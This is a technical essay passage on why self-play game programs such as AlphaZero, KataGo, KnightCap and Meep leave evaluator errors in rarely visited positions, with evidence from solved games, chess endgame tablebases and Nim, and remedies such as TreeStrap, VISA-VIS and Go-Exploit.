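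Accounts differ on how much of each game AlphaZero samples its moves for. In their preprint, Silver and colleagues describe selecting moves in proportion to visits and mention no cutoff, though they refer to AlphaGo Zero for unstated settings. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe sampling only the first few moves and then playing the most-visited move. In their AlphaZero runs on Connect Four, sampling stopped after 10 moves, and the curve of distinct positions visited at each depth bent sharply downwards at that point. The arithmetic below assumes sampling throughout the game, which gives exploration the best chance.

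Return to Black's choice between C and D, where D is worse for Black by 0.4 according to the evaluator. Suppose D has a prior of 0.05 after noise, the search makes 800 visits, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1.25, an illustrative value. Suppose also that every visit to D returns the same mistaken rating. PUCT keeps the scores of the two moves about equal, so D's bonus has to make up for its lower value:

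$$1.25 \times 0.05 \times \frac{\sqrt{800}}{1+N_D} \approx 0.4 + 0.04.$$

The extra 0.04 is C's remaining bonus. D gets about 3 visits, so at a temperature of 1 Black plays it about 0.4% of the time.

This is enough to correct D's rating. If each result moves the rating a tenth of the way towards -1, four wins bring it below 0, and Black then plays D by choice. It takes about 1,100 games that reach A to produce those four wins. The policy network slows this down by learning to give D a lower prior, perhaps cutting it to a single visit per search, but a few thousand games would still be enough, far fewer than the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played.

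Now suppose the barrier is longer. Black has to make five moves in a row that each look 0.4 worse than the alternative, and the win becomes visible only after the fifth. If the choices are independent, the chance that Black makes all five is about $0.004^5$, or close to $10^{-12}$. The table gives the expected number of games, out of 44 million, that contain such a sequence, assuming that every game reaches the position where it starts.

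| Rating deficit per move | Visits out of 800 | Chance per turn | Games with two such moves in a row | Games with five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.4% | 8,300 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.8% | 2,500 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.4% | 620 | 0.00003 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.1% | 70 | 0.0000001 |

At a deficit of 0.4, the five-move sequence has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of occurring even once in the training run, while a two-move sequence occurs hundreds of times.

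The choices are not independent, though, and the dependence can make the full sequence more or less likely. After two of the five moves, Black's search may already find the win. The other three then become Black's preferred moves, so the barrier is only two moves long. But a player who makes two of the moves and then returns to normal play has probably wasted them. The result will tend to be worse, and training will reinforce the low rating of those moves. Black can also resign before the last of the five, since each one makes the position look worse.

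Different sequences of moves can also lead to the same position. If the five moves can come in any order, 120 sequences reach it, which raises the chance to about 0.4%. And a network doesn't need to see one exact position to learn a pattern. If thousands of positions share whatever the evaluator misjudges, self-play may reach some of them, and training on those may correct the rest. The arithmetic is therefore strong evidence that noise will miss a particular long line, but much weaker evidence that it will miss a whole type of position.

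Early training adds some variety too, because a network with random weights plays almost at random. But both sides still play badly after reaching an unusual position, so the game's result is weak evidence of that position's true value. Later games also replace the early ones in the training data.

Adding enough noise to give each move in the five-move sequence a 10% chance would make the sequence occur in about 440 of the 44 million games. But a program that gave at least one inferior move this chance on every turn would play about eight inferior moves in a game with 40 moves per side. Trudeau and Bowling explain that randomness lets the program evaluate more varied positions, but the results then reflect weaker play. When they tuned AlphaZero for 9×9 Go, the best setting sampled only the first two moves and gave the noise a weight of 0.1.

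KataGo reduces part of this cost. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how it gives each move that the search has tried at the current position a minimum number of visits,

$$N_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N},$$

where $P$ is the prior after noise and $N$ the number of visits so far. With a prior of 0.05 and 800 visits, this is about 9 instead of 3. Most moves suggested by noise are bad, so KataGo then prunes the extra visits from the policy target. The search gets a better chance to notice that D wins, and the policy network does not learn to imitate failed experiments. But the position after D still gets a value target only if Black plays the move.

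### What the formal guarantees cover

Two theoretical results explain why training on a program's own games should work, and both depend on which positions those games contain.

The older one comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert such as a human driver. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a problem with the obvious method, which is to train on the expert's own behaviour. A learner that errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because one mistake can take it into states the expert never visited. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes.

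Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the states that came up, adds these answers to the data and retrains. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the learned policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\big] \le \epsilon_N + O(1/T).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $d_{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of states that the learned policy itself visits, and $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy over the states collected in all $N$ rounds. If one deviation from the expert adds a penalty of at most one unit, the 1% error rate now leads to about one mistake in 100 steps, plus a constant.

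Self-play has the same structure, since the program visits positions, gets labels for them and retrains. But the theorem assumes an expert who can label every visited state, and AlphaZero's labels come from games between two copies of itself. The theorem also assumes a bounded, strongly convex loss, which rules out separate local minima. A deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. The version above allows unlimited data in each round, though Ross and colleagues also prove one for finite samples.

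Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would cover an average over the learner's own states. Suppose self-play visits states with distribution $p$, and a new opponent leads the program into states with distribution $q$. All that follows about the new average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell] \le \max_s \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell].$$

If the opponent can always force a position that self-play reaches with probability $10^{-12}$, the factor is at least $10^{12}$, and the bound is too loose to be useful. The program can do very well on average and still be completely wrong in that position.

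*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) proves a result closer to what a game player needs. Its algorithm, ReBeL, extends self-play with search to games with hidden information, such as poker. Instead of a board position, ReBeL uses a public belief state, which records what both players have seen and how likely each hidden situation is. In chess or Go, the public belief state is just the board position, so ReBeL becomes similar to AlphaZero with a different search.

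Theorem 2 of the paper bounds the value error by

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}$$

for any state that could be encountered during play. $C$ is a constant that depends on the game, and $T$ is now the number of iterations of the search algorithm, so four times as many iterations halve the bound. The appendix puts the result slightly differently, saying that the learned values correspond to a policy within $C/\sqrt{T}$ of equilibrium.

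This guarantee does cover D. In ReBeL's training, one player makes a random move with some fixed probability while the other follows the search, so Black sometimes plays D regardless of how D is rated. Brown and colleagues note that positions that arise only if both players deviate are irrelevant. This doesn't apply to an adversary's positions, which can arise when only one player deviates.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, however. It replaces the neural network with an idealised table that returns the latest value for every state it has sampled and 0 for all others. This table always distinguishes F from similar positions, and correcting one state's value never changes another's. The proof also assumes unlimited training, so any state with a positive probability eventually comes up as often as necessary.

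ReBeL's experiments used a 25% chance of a random move. With thirty legal moves at each turn, the exploring player would make five particular moves at random with probability $(0.25/30)^5$, or about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, which is one game in 25 billion. That is about forty times the estimate for AlphaZero. The theorem covers the position at the end of such a line, but a training run of practical length would almost certainly never reach it.

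A further theorem by Brown and colleagues bounds how far ReBeL's play is from equilibrium if the value network's error is at most $\delta$ at every state where the search stops and relies on it. One badly misjudged state violates this condition, however rarely it came up in training, so a low average error does not guarantee play that no opponent can exploit.

Training on random positions is also a poor way to meet this condition. Brown and colleagues compare it to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, since most of the resulting positions would never matter in a game. When they tried the equivalent in a simplified form of poker, the value network learned nothing useful.

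## KnightCap and Meep: training on the positions a search looks at

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Arthur Samuel, 1959) describes a program that adjusted its evaluator to match the scores its own search found a turn later. The program also learned by playing itself, but Samuel had relatively little success while one changing evaluator played both sides. He then split the program into two players, Alpha, which adjusted its evaluator after every move, and Beta, which kept the same one for a whole game. Whenever Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's evaluator. With two evaluators in a game, one player may enter a position that the other would avoid.

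AlphaZero's value targets come only from positions played in its own games. KnightCap and Meep, two earlier chess programs, varied the source of the games and the choice of positions separately, so their results give some idea of how much each matters.

### KnightCap and TDLeaf

KnightCap used a minimax search, which assumes that each side always picks the move with the best score for itself. Following these choices from the current position gives the predicted line of play. The evaluator's rating of the last position in that line becomes the score of the whole search, so correcting a wrong score means correcting that rating.

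This is the idea behind TDLeaf, the training method that Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, tested in KnightCap. Let $\ell_t$ be the last position of the expected line at the program's turn $t$, and let $v_w$ be the evaluator with weights $w$. The change in the search's score from one turn to the next is

$$d_t = v_w(\ell_{t+1}) - v_w(\ell_t),$$

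and the last of these changes uses the actual result of the game. After the game, the program updates its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_t \nabla v_w(\ell_t) \sum_{j \ge t} \lambda^{\,j-t}\, d_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a change in the score reaches. At $\lambda = 0$, each rating moves towards the score one turn later, and at $\lambda = 1$ it moves towards the final result. KnightCap used 0.7. Suppose its search returns +0.4 on two consecutive turns and -0.2 on the third. The drop of 0.6 counts in full against the second turn's rating and as 0.42 against the first turn's.

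The position $\ell_t$ may never occur in the game, because the opponent may leave the expected line. So TDLeaf trains on searched positions, but only one per turn, and always from the line the search rated best.

For their main experiment, Baxter and colleagues set every weight in the evaluator to zero except the piece values. They let KnightCap play 25 games on an internet chess server without learning, which gave it a rating of about 1,650, the level of a decent club player. Then they switched TDLeaf on. After 308 games in three days, KnightCap had reached about 2,150, which is master level. *TDLeaf(lambda)*, a companion paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, gives 2,110, and both figures have a margin of about 50. Two repetitions ended at a similar level, although at least one took nearly twice as many games.

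A variant of the experiment kept the internet opponents and the deep search but trained the evaluator on the positions on the board. It gained only 200 points in 300 games. Baxter and colleagues say it gained less because the positions at the end of the search differ in kind from those on the board. That seems plausible for chess, where KnightCap searched five to ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. In backgammon, where the search looked two moves ahead, neither method improved a network that had already learned from ordinary self-play.

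### Self-play against varied opponents

Baxter and colleagues then reset the weights to the same starting values and let KnightCap learn from 600 games against itself, about twice as many as in the internet run. With learning switched off, the self-play version scored 11% in a 100-game match against the internet version. By the usual rating formula, that score corresponds to a gap of about 360 points. If the internet version was still playing at 2,150, self-play had raised KnightCap from 1,650 to roughly 1,800.

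Part of the explanation is that KnightCap had no source of randomness. A deterministic chess program playing itself tends to repeat much the same game, whereas the dice in backgammon make each game different. The repetition would matter less if the repeated games resembled those KnightCap played elsewhere, but a program that judges positions only by the value of the pieces plays very differently from a human of the same strength.

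In *KnightCap*, an earlier version of the study, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver also argue that strong opponents supply information that self-play lacks. A stronger player steers the game into positions that KnightCap cannot avoid and that its evaluator misjudges. In self-play the program also finds misjudged positions, but not the kinds that matter against other strong players. An opponent on a chess server doesn't share KnightCap's misjudgments and may well play a move like D in the small game tree.

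In games against other players, an opponent's blunder raises KnightCap's score even though its earlier rating was correct, and training on that rise would teach it to expect blunders. Baxter and colleagues therefore ignored any rise in the score unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move. They kept every fall because they took a falling score as a sign of a mistake.

The match is weaker evidence against self-play in general than the 11% suggests. The self-play training lasted only 600 games and had no exploration noise, while AlphaZero trained on 44 million games with it. Baxter and colleagues also mention work by Beal and Smith, who used essentially the same training method in self-play with some random moves and obtained sensible piece values in about 2,000 games, though their evaluator had nothing else to learn. Internet opponents were not enough by themselves either. When Baxter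 and colleagues started every weight at the value of a pawn, KnightCap gained only about 300 rating points in more than 1,000 games and ended near 1,550.

Even the successful version stopped improving at a rating of around 2,150. Baxter and colleagues say this was mainly because it had no opening library and kept playing into the same weak lines. Its evaluator was a weighted sum of general features such as doubled pawns and castling, so it probably could not lower its score for one bad opening without also changing its scores for many good ones.

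### RootStrap and TreeStrap

Meep kept self-play as its source of games but changed which positions the evaluator learned from. In *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, Veness, Silver and colleagues object that TDLeaf discards nearly everything the search has worked out, since it updates only one value in a tree that may contain millions. They add that many positions in a large tree come from strange moves that nobody would play. The search still has to rate these positions, and one wildly wrong rating can pass up the tree and change the move the program chooses.

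They propose two methods. RootStrap trains the rating of the position on the board, the root of the tree, towards the score that the search has just found for it. TreeStrap does the same for every position inside the tree, so that each one moves towards the score that the search found below it. If $V(s)$ is the search's score for a position $s$ and $H(s)$ is the evaluator's own rating, TreeStrap changes the weights by

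$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{s \in T} \big(V(s) - H(s)\big)\,\phi(s),$$

where $T$ is the set of positions in the tree, $\eta$ is the step size and $\phi(s)$ lists the features of the position. RootStrap uses only the term for the root. At the outer edge of the tree the search has looked no further, so $V(s)$ equals $H(s)$ and nothing changes.

An example with three positions shows the difference. White can again play A, which draws, or B, which loses. The evaluator rates the position before the move (the root) at +0.2, the position after A at 0 and the position after B at +0.4. This time Black can answer B with immediate checkmate. The search finds the checkmate and scores B at -1. It looks no further than the position after A, so A keeps the evaluator's rating of 0. The root's score is therefore 0, and White plays A.

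| Training method | Before the move (+0.2) | After A (0) | After B (+0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game results, as in AlphaZero | Towards the result | Towards the result | No target |
| TDLeaf | No target | Towards later search scores | No target |
| RootStrap | Towards 0 | No target on this turn | No target |
| TreeStrap | Towards 0 | No target on this turn | Towards -1 |

Only TreeStrap corrects B's rating, which is wrong in the same way as E's in the small game tree. It keeps correcting the rating even after White no longer prefers B, so repeated searches can bring the rating down to -1.

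Meep mostly used alpha-beta search, a faster form of minimax that abandons a move once it is clearly no better than an alternative. Suppose the search has already scored A at 0, and the first reply to B that it examines gives -0.2. B cannot then be worth more than -0.2, so the search moves on without looking for the checkmate. TreeStrap lowers B's rating towards -0.2 but no further, because the search has not found how much lower B's value is. This partial correction is enough to put B below A.

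### How strong Meep became

Veness and colleagues gave Meep an evaluator with 1,812 features and small random weights, then used self-play to train one version with each method. A small opening book provided some variety, and after that the program always played the move its search rated best. Every training game had the same time limit, so time spent learning left less time for search. The trained versions then played a tournament of about 16,000 games.

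| Training method | Best rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | 2,157 | 31 |
| TreeStrap with plain minimax | 1,807 | 32 |
| RootStrap with alpha-beta | 1,362 | 59 |
| TDLeaf | 1,068 | 36 |
| Untrained | 250 | 63 |

Veness and colleagues arbitrarily set the untrained program's rating at 250, so only the differences between their ratings are meaningful, and the ratings can't be compared with KnightCap's. The most important comparison here is between TreeStrap and RootStrap with the same alpha-beta search. Both learn from search scores in self-play, but their ratings differ by almost 800 points, which by the usual formula means the stronger program wins about 99% of the games.

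I would not credit all of this to the avoided positions, since TreeStrap also gets vastly more training examples from each search.

Veness and colleagues did not test a version that received the same number of examples from lines the program went on to play. But their argument about strange positions is a good reason to expect that some of the gain came from the lines it avoided.

In the tournament, TDLeaf reached only the level of a weak amateur when trained by self-play from random weights. Its targets come from later turns, so they are accurate only if both sides play well in between. TreeStrap's targets come from the current search, which is based on good replies whether or not the opponent would find them.

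Veness and colleagues then entered Meep on the Internet Chess Club, where it played mostly humans. With weights from self-play alone, its rating moved between 1,950 and 2,197 over about 1,000 games, which they describe as weak master level. With a second set of weights, trained in games against the strong commercial program Shredder, its rating ranged from 2,154 to 2,338. Training against a better opponent therefore still added roughly 150 points, much less than the gap in KnightCap's match. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that training on the whole tree makes up for part of what self-play lacks.

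### Errors that the whole subtree shares

TreeStrap's targets are the evaluator's own ratings from deeper in the tree, except where the search reaches the end of a game. In the original two-move example, the search cannot reach Black's refutation of B, so its score for B is +0.4, the same as the evaluator's rating. The difference $V(s) - H(s)$ is then zero, so TreeStrap leaves the rating unchanged. White plays B and loses, but TreeStrap does not use the loss as a target for B.

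B's rating does eventually reflect the loss if White keeps playing the line. Suppose the checkmate comes 20 moves after B, counting both sides, the search looks four moves ahead, and each update corrects a rating completely. The first lost game corrects the played positions within four moves of the checkmate, the second corrects those within eight, and the fifth corrects B. Training on the final result would have given B a target of -1 after the first game.

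When the players avoid a line, no search starts from inside it, so the training targets for its positions can draw on nothing deeper than a search from the nearest played position can reach. If Black's win after D lies beyond that point, D keeps its rating of +0.4 under TreeStrap too, unless training on similar positions happens to lower it. TreeStrap thus corrects the ratings of moves that the program avoids because its search has refuted them, but it has no particular advantage in correcting those of moves that the program avoids because both the search and the evaluator misjudge them.

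Adding TreeStrap to AlphaZero would also pose some problems. AlphaZero's search averages its ratings, so a refutation found late counts for less. In the earlier example of a late refutation, the search turned away from B once B's average fell slightly below 0, and using that average as the training target would leave most of the error in place. Many positions deep in the tree get only one visit, so their average is just the evaluator's original rating. Meep's evaluator was also linear, and *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) notes that earlier work on training from the whole tree had been limited to linear evaluators. Go-Exploit, Trudeau and Bowling's modification of AlphaZero, starts new training games from searched positions, so it can train on those positions using actual game results instead of search scores.

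## Solved games: checking AlphaZero against the true value of every position

Self-play gives no direct sign of an error like the one at D, because no training game reaches that position. But in a small enough game, a computer can calculate the true value of every position, including those that no sensible player would enter. Researchers have used such calculations to check AlphaZero-style programs in simple board games, chess endings and Nim.

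### Perfect play with an inaccurate evaluator

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on Tic-Tac-Toe, 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four. Standard Tic-Tac-Toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could check the evaluator in all of them. The program trained on 500,000 games, about 90 for every position, and made 25 search visits per move. It soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, which is the best possible result.

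AlphaZero's evaluator was much less reliable. Grupen and colleagues measured the squared difference between its rating and the true value, which can be at most 4. The error in a drawn position cannot exceed 1, so a larger error means the evaluator favoured the wrong player. Some errors clustered just above 1 and others above 3.5, where the evaluator was almost certain of the wrong winner. About 4% of positions had an error above 3. The average generalisation error was 1.44. Rating every position 0 would have been more accurate, since the error would never exceed 1.

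The errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never. This fits the explanation that self-play leaves errors uncorrected in positions it doesn't test, but rare positions might also be harder to judge. In a comparison run, each training game started from a random legal position, so the program visited every position many times. The large errors practically disappeared, which makes it much less likely that difficulty caused them. The network could represent the true values, but ordinary self-play had not supplied the positions it needed to learn them.

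The program lost no games because of the bad ratings. Suppose White can complete a row immediately, but the evaluator rates the position at -0.9. The search tries the winning move, reaches the end of the game and uses the actual result of +1, so White wins regardless of the rating. Earlier in the game, the program avoids many of the positions it misjudges, and others arise only after mistakes that a perfect opponent never makes. A match tests only the choice of move in the positions that come up, which is a small part of what the evaluator has to get right.

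The policy network can also make up for the evaluator. Grupen and colleagues found positions where the policy chose a winning move while the evaluator predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training has no penalty for such contradictions. To measure the disagreement, the authors turn the ratings into move probabilities,

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}},$$

where $v(s_a)$ is the rating of the position after move $a$ for the player who makes it. They then calculate the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the search's move probabilities and these.

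By this measure the random-start run did worse than ordinary AlphaZero, although its evaluator was nearly perfect. Grupen and colleagues conclude that an accurate evaluator can still be inconsistent with its policy. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measure itself, so the direct value errors are better evidence. If one move wins and four lose, perfectly accurate ratings give the winning move a probability of only 65%, so a search that always plays it has a divergence of 0.43. If five moves all draw and the search always plays the same one, the divergence is 1.61 even though nothing is wrong.

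### VISA-VIS: playing moves that the evaluator prefers

The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The first, value-informed selection (VIS), sometimes draws the program's move from $\pi_v$ instead of from the visit counts. This should help with errors like the one at E in the small game tree, where the search always found the refutation and White never played the move. With VIS, White sometimes moves to E because of its raw rating, and training then gets a game result for that position.

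VIS should also reach D, because $\pi_v$ is very random. Ratings only range from -1 to +1, so the formula gives bad moves a substantial probability. If C is rated 0 and D is rated -0.4 for Black, Black would play D on 40% of the turns that use this rule.

Value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA) needs no extra games. For each training position, it generates rotations, reflections and a version with the two players' pieces swapped, then adds the version whose rating differs most from the original's to the training data. The new label is correct whenever the original label was, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result and swapping the pieces reverses it. VISA resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers more than ordinary self-play does, because it selects inputs for which the evaluator's ratings seem inconsistent and the labels are already known.

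In Tic-Tac-Toe, VISA-VIS reduced the average generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64 (about 56%) and the share of positions with an error above 3 to 0.6%. The larger games had too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues looked for ones with large errors. They had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move its search ranked lowest, and collected the endgame positions where the evaluator's error was above 1. This produced 10,241 positions in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. On these positions, VISA-VIS reduced the average error from 2.63 to 1.20 (about 55%) in the 4×4 game and from 2.36 to 1.29 (45%) in Connect Four.

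This comparison somewhat favours VIS. The positions were chosen because AlphaZero misjudged them, and a network with different random weights would probably do better on some of them by luck. Luck cannot explain much of the gain in the 4×4 game, though, because three separately trained AlphaZero networks had all misjudged those positions. A more serious gap is that the comparison did not include a version of AlphaZero that simply played more random moves, so some of the benefit of VIS may come from the extra randomness.

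### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tablebases

Chess is unsolved, but databases called endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) uses them to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It counts a move as a mistake if the move turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

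With three pieces on the board, a strong Leela network made five mistakes without search and none with 400 visits. The table gives its mistakes with four pieces, a king and one other piece for each side. The figures for 1,600 visits come from a thesis by Haque (2021), also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*.

| Ending | Positions tested | Mistakes without search | With 400 visits | With 1,600 visits |
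|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |

Overall, the trained network's raw policy, used without search, erred in 0.23% of the four-piece positions. A 400-visit search reduced this to 0.003%. An early network, saved after 60 training updates, erred in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with a 400-visit search. The trained network was therefore more accurate without search than the early network was with it.

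Many of the remaining mistakes are in exceptions to a general rule. A queen usually beats a rook, and only about 5% of the tested positions in that ending were draws. The strong network's raw policy erred in about 2% of these draws, against 0.15% of the wins. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested a later version of Leela with a less accurate network and found the same pattern, with error rates of 4.6% in the draws and 0.8% in the wins. Among won positions, this network's error rate was highest with a bishop and knight against a pawn, at 3.4%.

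Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by how many moves perfect play needs to reach checkmate. For draws, they used the longest distance to checkmate after a losing move. The raw policy erred most in groups with few positions, even when checkmate was close. With a 400-visit search, mistakes remained only at greater distances and no longer depended on group size. So search removed the mistakes that rarity seems to cause, provided the end of the game was near enough.

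This resembles the Tic-Tac-Toe result but is weaker evidence. A group that is small in the tablebase may not be rare in Leela's training games, and Haque and colleagues left counting the training positions to future work. They also scored Leela's moves across the tablebases but looked at the evaluator's ratings only in selected examples.

Some of those examples show search replacing a correct move with a mistake. In one pawn ending, White could win by advancing a pawn or draw with a king move. The policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, but the evaluator rated the resulting position at 0.11, compared with 0.15 after the king move, so the search ranked the king move first. After about 2,200 visits, it reached positions deeper in the winning line that the evaluator rated above 0.99, and by 2,700 visits it had switched to the pawn move. In a five-piece position from Haque's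 thesis, the search abandoned a winning move after 36 visits and chose drawing moves until it had made more than 80,000 visits.

That position comes from the ending with a queen and rook against a queen. Leela erred in 1.86% of 830,716 sampled positions from this ending without search, and in 0.028% with 1,600 visits. These rates are about 8 and 65 times the averages for four-piece endings. Haque chose the ending partly because it contains difficult positions, so the extra piece does not account for the whole increase. The raw policy immediately picked a winning move in the ending's longest win, which takes 131 moves counting both sides, so a long win is not necessarily a hard one.

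### Nim: a pattern that the network struggles to learn

More varied starting positions nearly eliminated the large errors in Tic-Tac-Toe, but they may not be enough for Nim. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. It is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position.

When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move loses against correct play exactly when every column has an even number of ones. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. If the last heap has 7 counters instead of 6, the player to move can win by taking one counter from that heap.

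The parity problem, deciding whether a count is odd or even, is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn from examples. A single change anywhere reverses the answer. A player who sees all but one heap generally can't tell who is winning, whereas a player who sees part of a chess or Go board can usually make a reasonable guess.

This matters a lot at the start of self-play, when both sides play almost at random. In chess, the side with an extra queen wins more often even when both sides play badly, so the evaluator can learn that queens are valuable, and the next games are a little better. In Nim, the results of random play have little to do with the true values of the early positions. Without a useful evaluator, the players keep making mistakes, and their games keep producing unreliable labels.

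In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They measured how often the evaluator picked the right winner, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
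| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also barely better than random at finding a winning move.

Some of the fall in accuracy may come from too little coverage in training rather than from the network's inability to fit the pattern. If each of 500 training rounds used 100 games of the length that random play produces, the program saw about 130 positions for every possible position with five heaps, but only about 1.2 with seven. Zhou and Riis ran controlled experiments to separate the causes, and concluded that the main obstacle is the network's difficulty in learning parity. They also cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels reduces a network to guessing on moderately long parity problems. Other researchers have built networks that compute parity perfectly with weights set by hand, so the difficulty lies in learning the rule from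 examples.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which plays correctly in every legal position. Their example is Nim with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player takes the heap of two, after which the players can only remove single counters, and the first player takes the last one. A champion needs to memorise only that first move, but an expert would have to tell whether any number of single counters is odd or even, which self-play gives the program little reason to learn.

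Giving the network different information may help more than playing additional games. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) proposes showing it a short history of moves. Suppose the opponent faces heaps of 3, 5 and 6, a lost position, and reduces the 6 to 4. This changes only the middle binary column, so the program can restore the balance by reducing the 3 to 1, without counting the ones in every heap again. The shortcut works only if the previous position was balanced, so it helps the program keep a win but not determine who is winning in an arbitrary position. The paper's theory also covers only a restricted class of networks and does not guarantee that training would find the shortcut.

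### What carries over to chess and Go

In Go, the evaluator's errors cannot depend simply on how often training visited a position, because almost every position after the opening is new to the program, yet the evaluator is good enough to support superhuman play. In larger games, errors probably depend on how often training visits similar positions. AlphaZero's networks for chess and Go are also far larger than the one Grupen and colleagues used, and may generalise better.

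Search hides errors less well in larger games because it rarely reaches the end of the game. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and the chess program Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela had not found the checkmate after more than a million visits. Parity problems also appear in chess, usually in endings where the player who runs out of safe moves loses, but search often corrects the policy's errors there. In a pawn ending built to imitate a small game of Nim, Leela's policy gave a losing move a probability of 50%, but the search found the winning move within a few visits.

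*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) provides the closest comparison for Go. It tested KataGo on 22 endgame puzzles that divide the board into separate small areas, with a winning margin of half a point. As in Nim, the right move depends on how the areas combine, and an exact solver can find it. A strong KataGo network solved 58% of the original puzzles without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the search grew towards 102,400 visits, its success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later went back to a losing one, because it gave the two moves similar ratings.

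These are composed puzzles in which a tiny misjudgement loses the game, so they give little evidence of how often KataGo errs in ordinary play. In easier positions taken from perfect play of the puzzles, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games against the solver. The puzzles still show that a superhuman program's evaluator can fail to separate winning moves from losing ones, and that a longer search does not reliably correct the error.

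Starting each game from a random legal position was the remedy that worked best in Tic-Tac-Toe, but it is unlikely to help in Go. Grupen and colleagues say that it does not scale to more complex games.

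## Go-Exploit, regret-guided restarts and search-contempt: changing which positions are played

A program can start training games from positions that earlier games or searches reached, instead of from random legal positions. Researchers call the choice of starting positions search control. KataGo uses a mild form of it, while Go-Exploit and Regret-Guided Search Control rely on it heavily. Search-contempt, a modified tree search, keeps the usual starting position and changes which moves the program plays.

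### KataGo's random openings and branches

KataGo begins each training game with moves drawn from the policy network without search, averaging about 14 on a full-size board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* also describes two kinds of branch. In one, used in 5% of games, KataGo takes an early position, picks between 3 and 10 moves at random, evaluates each once and plays the best. It adjusts komi, the points White receives for moving second, to make the game fair. It then plays to the end, so the unusual opening gets a real game result.

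The second kind of branch occurs at 2.5% of all positions. KataGo tries one alternative move, runs a full search on the new position, and uses the search's estimate as the value target. It continues a quarter of these branches for another move. It draws the alternative move from the policy network 70% of the time, from a flattened version of the policy 25% of the time, and completely at random the other 5%.

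In the small game tree, Black's winning move D had a prior of 0.05. With C as the only other move, KataGo would branch into D about once for every 375 games that reach the position. If a search starting after D finds Black's win, the label will be close to -1. If the win is too deep for the search to find, the label will be about +0.4, the same as the mistaken rating, which is a weakness TreeStrap's targets also had.

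According to the KataGo paper, these settings probably have only a limited effect on playing strength, beyond supplying the minimum randomness needed. They mainly prepare KataGo to analyse human games, which contain many positions that strong programs avoid.

### Go-Exploit: restarting from an archive

Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit varies the starting positions of training games much more than KataGo does. It starts each training game from the normal position with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise from a position chosen uniformly at random from an archive. It then plays to the end and trains on the result as AlphaZero would. In the best settings $\lambda$ was at most 0.1, so at least nine games in ten started from the archive.

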